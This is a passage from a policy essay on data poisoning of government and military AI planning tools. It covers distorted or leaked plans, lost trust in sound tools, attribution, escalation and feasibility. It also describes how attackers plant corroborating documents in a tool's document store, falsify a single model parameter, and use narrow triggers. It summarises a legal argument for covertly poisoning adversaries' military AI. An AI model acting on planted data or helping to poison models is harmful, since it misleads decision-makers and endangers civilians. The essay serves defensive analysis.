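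The senators want professional standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review process could guarantee that, for AI or for human analysts. A more practical rule would be to trace the decisive claim to at least two independent sources before any step that is hard to reverse. This would probably have stopped the ship report before aircraft took off, and would have forced an attacker to falsify two sources instead of one.

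### A worse plan

If poisoned data leads the headquarters to choose the second port, its 6,000 tonnes of supplies take twelve days to clear instead of ten. The two-day delay may not matter much. The greater danger is that the attacker, having influenced the choice, knows which port the headquarters will probably use. An adversary can therefore gain some of the benefits of espionage without stealing a plan.

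Governments used false information to influence their enemies' decisions long before AI. In 1944 British double agents sent German intelligence false reports that the main Allied landing would come near Calais, and the Germans kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. To the German command, the agents looked like several separate sources that agreed with one another. An attacker can create the same false agreement by planting several documents in a tool's document store.

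Civil plans can fail in the same way. A false river-level reading could lead an emergency agency to evacuate the wrong district. Officials would discover the mistake within hours, but they would already have sent the buses there.

### A revealed plan

An adversary that reads a plan has time to prepare against it. Suppose the adversary has enough mines to close one port for 15 days. Without the plan, it has to guess among the three ports and is right a third of the time, so the average delay is five days, compared with 15 if it has the plan. If the adversary has already mined the first port when the headquarters learns of the theft, the headquarters can switch to the second and lose only two days, as long as the ships can still change course.

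A stolen plan is most useful to an adversary while the headquarters doesn't know about the theft, so the adversary has reason to hide how it got its information. During the Second World War, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to find a convoy they had already located through decoded messages, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. A government should check for unauthorised access to its plans if an opponent seems unusually lucky.

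A plan also contains the staff's assumptions. If it depends on one fuel depot or on a neighbouring country's permission to cross its territory, an adversary who reads it can attack the depot or put pressure on the neighbour. In civil government, a vaccine supplier who read a health ministry's purchasing plan would know the most the ministry would pay and could refuse to go below it.

Plans also leak without AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon's watchdog found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had endangered troops by using the messaging app Signal, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth's Signal use endangered troops* (2025). A better model or cleaner data would not have prevented that. A planning tool adds to the risk mainly because it gathers many plans in one place. The breaches of November 2026 suggested the same about other government systems.

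### A sound tool that nobody trusts

An adversary can also do harm by persuading staff that a sound tool has been corrupted. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that people with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He warned that this would affect operations and the United States' ability to unite people behind a response to an attack (Defense One, 2026). He was speaking about digital information in general, but planning tools also depend on leaders' confidence.

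A simple calculation shows how little suspicion is needed. Let *p* be the staff's estimate of the chance that someone has poisoned the tool. Suppose a sound tool saves four days of work, while acting on a poisoned recommendation costs 20 days. On average, the staff does better without the tool when

20*p* > 4(1 − *p*),

which is when *p* is above one-sixth, or about 17%. A believable rumour might be enough to raise the estimate that far.

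An independent check protects plans from bad advice and also makes staff less likely to abandon a sound tool because of rumours. If the check catches 80% of poisoned recommendations, the average time lost by relying on a poisoned tool falls from 20 days to four. The staff should then keep using the tool until *p* reaches 50%, ignoring the time that the check takes.

Staff who trust a tool too much can easily accept a poisoned recommendation. When the attack comes to light, the same staff may reject everything the tool produces, including sound advice. Suspicion can also spread beyond the agency. The senators warned that AI errors in American intelligence could weaken the trust of the public and of foreign partners. An ally that doubts a warning may delay its own response even if the warning is correct.

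| Effect | What the adversary needs | How the government might notice | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse plan | A false result that officers believe | Independent evidence contradicts the tool | A check of the evidence before any step that is hard to reverse |
| A revealed plan | Access to the plan, and time to prepare | Access logs, or an opponent who seems too well prepared | Alternatives that staff can switch to quickly |
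| Lost trust | A believable rumour or one known incident | Officers reject advice that later proves right | Regular tests, and manual methods that staff have practised |

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, the product of a study with NATO's chief scientist, recommends preparing for failures by rehearsing backup ways of passing on information. This would help as much when officers stop trusting a tool as it would in a cyberattack, because officers who can manage without the tool have time to find out whether their suspicion is justified.

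### Who did it, and what happens next?

If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship and sailors had died, both governments would have wanted to know where the false report came from. An investigation might then have found a planted document among the chatbot's sources. China would have had little reason to plant it, but a third country that wanted the two powers to fight might have had one. The victims of such an attack could easily blame each other.

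The Atlantic Council concludes that complex military AI makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from ordinary failure, so a government can retaliate against a country that did nothing, or mistake an attack for a fault and leave the attacker free to try again. Both mistakes are more likely in a crisis, because investigators may need weeks to trace a falsified record and leaders may have only hours to decide. Good provenance records therefore help to prevent escalation.

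In September 2026 RAND Europe published *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study for the British foreign ministry. It examines how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution (working out who was responsible). It argues that researchers have concentrated on what happens when military AI works well and paid little attention to what happens when someone disrupts it.

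Deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other's forces. A government that thinks it has secretly corrupted an opponent's planning tools may take the opponent's threats less seriously. If it has overestimated its success, it could start a war that it wrongly expects to win easily. If the opponent's leaders suspect that someone has corrupted their systems, they may feel pressure to act while the systems still seem to work.

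The Atlantic Council is less worried about escalation. It argues that the effects on the ground drive escalation, whether or not a system uses AI. For its study, experts at a workshop ranked possible responses to an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered a nuclear burst to disable electronics politically unacceptable. The exercise is weaker evidence about how leaders would respond to a poisoned plan, because a drone attack is visible and leaves wreckage, while leaders given a poisoned plan might not know whether an attack had happened.

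### How serious is the threat?

Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability" and "no longer a hypothetical" one. His main argument is that a conventional cyberattack usually requires a way into a protected system and propaganda has to reach and persuade people, whereas a poisoner may only have to leave false material where a future model will collect it. The person who is misled may never see that material, only an answer from a tool they trust. Defenders then have to spend far more to find the falsehood than the attacker spent to plant it.

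The Atlantic Council holds that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. It says the consequences change, because interference with data or models can affect NATO's ability to decide and act once commanders depend on them. It regards people, who already fall for phishing and their own biases, as the most vulnerable part of any AI system. The ship case fits that view, since the chatbot's error mattered only because people passed it on.

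Both sides agree that corrupted data could seriously damage military decisions. Hershkovitz is right that poisoning without a break-in differs from most cyberattacks, but the double agents of 1944 didn't have to break into anything either. Whether poisoning is new therefore depends on whether one compares it with hacking or with deception. The comparison matters because a government that treats poisoning only as a computer security problem may leave out the intelligence officers who know most about deception.

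A more important disagreement is whether such attacks are feasible. In a 2022 study, RAND researchers questioned whether adversarial attacks on military AI are practical in real operations. For planning tools, scepticism is most justified for attacks through web text, because an outsider has to guess what users will ask the tool and usually can't test the result. There is least reason to doubt the feasibility of attacks by people who already have access, since they might need to falsify only one parameter, as in the Lanchester example.

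Together, Hershkovitz's four main cases are good evidence that attackers can plant data and that planted data can change a model's output, but much weaker evidence that anyone can steer a government's decision. The cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it; the 2023 research on poisoning Wikipedia and lists of web addresses; the Pravda network; and the warfarin experiment.

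None of the four involved a government planning tool, and the cyber agencies' joint guidance on AI data security describes no such attack either. A confirmed case would have been the most persuasive example for these publications to use, so its absence suggests that there is no public evidence that poisoning has corrupted official plans. It may still have happened, because a government would have strong reasons to keep an attack secret and could not announce one it had missed.

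### May a government poison an adversary's systems?

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a U.S. Army lawyer, makes a legal case that the United States should poison the military AI of countries such as China and Russia. Title 50 of the United States Code allows covert action, defined as activities that influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without an open American role. The president must approve each one in a formal finding and notify Congress. Conti reasons that poisoning fits this definition because it secretly weakens a foreign military capability. Intelligence agencies could lead the operation, with technical help from the Defense Department, and could begin in peacetime.

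He considers using a compromised engineer inside the adversary's AI programme the hardest and riskiest method, but the most likely to succeed. He also sees value in commanders losing trust in their targeting software, because they may hesitate or go back to slower human methods even if the software is only slightly worse than before.

Conti applies three principles from the law of armed conflict, though he acknowledges that they do not bind poisoning operations in peacetime. Distinction means targeting military systems and avoiding civilian ones. Proportionality rules out civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, so he wants triggers that work only in clearly military situations. Necessity requires a concrete military advantage. On this point, he claims only that poisoning makes misidentification more likely.

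The objections to his proposal are mostly about whether the attacker could control the effects. Military and civilian models often share training data, so poison planted in that data could end up in a hospital's software. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that an operation meant only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. A narrow trigger would reduce this danger only if it still worked as intended in the adversary's finished system.

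Conti thinks an adversary might keep using a poisoned system if it is still destructive enough to be useful. Civilians are in the most danger in that case, because a weapon whose model has learned to misidentify American vehicles may fire at something else, and whoever poisoned the model cannot control what it hits. He concedes that the adversary could then blame the United States for the deaths, and that such operations could erode trust in AI worldwide. He accepts these risks because he prioritizes national security and the safety of American troops.

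Retaliation is another problem, and Conti thinks the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. He sees the threat as a reason to build offensive and defensive abilities together. A critic could argue instead that the country with the most to lose from poisoned data should try to discourage the practice.

Title 50 determines who in the American government may approve an operation, but not whether the operation violates another state's sovereignty under international law. It also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policy or media. An agency that planted false text on the open web to mislead a Chinese model might not intend this, but American developers could also collect the text, and their models could repeat it to American officials.
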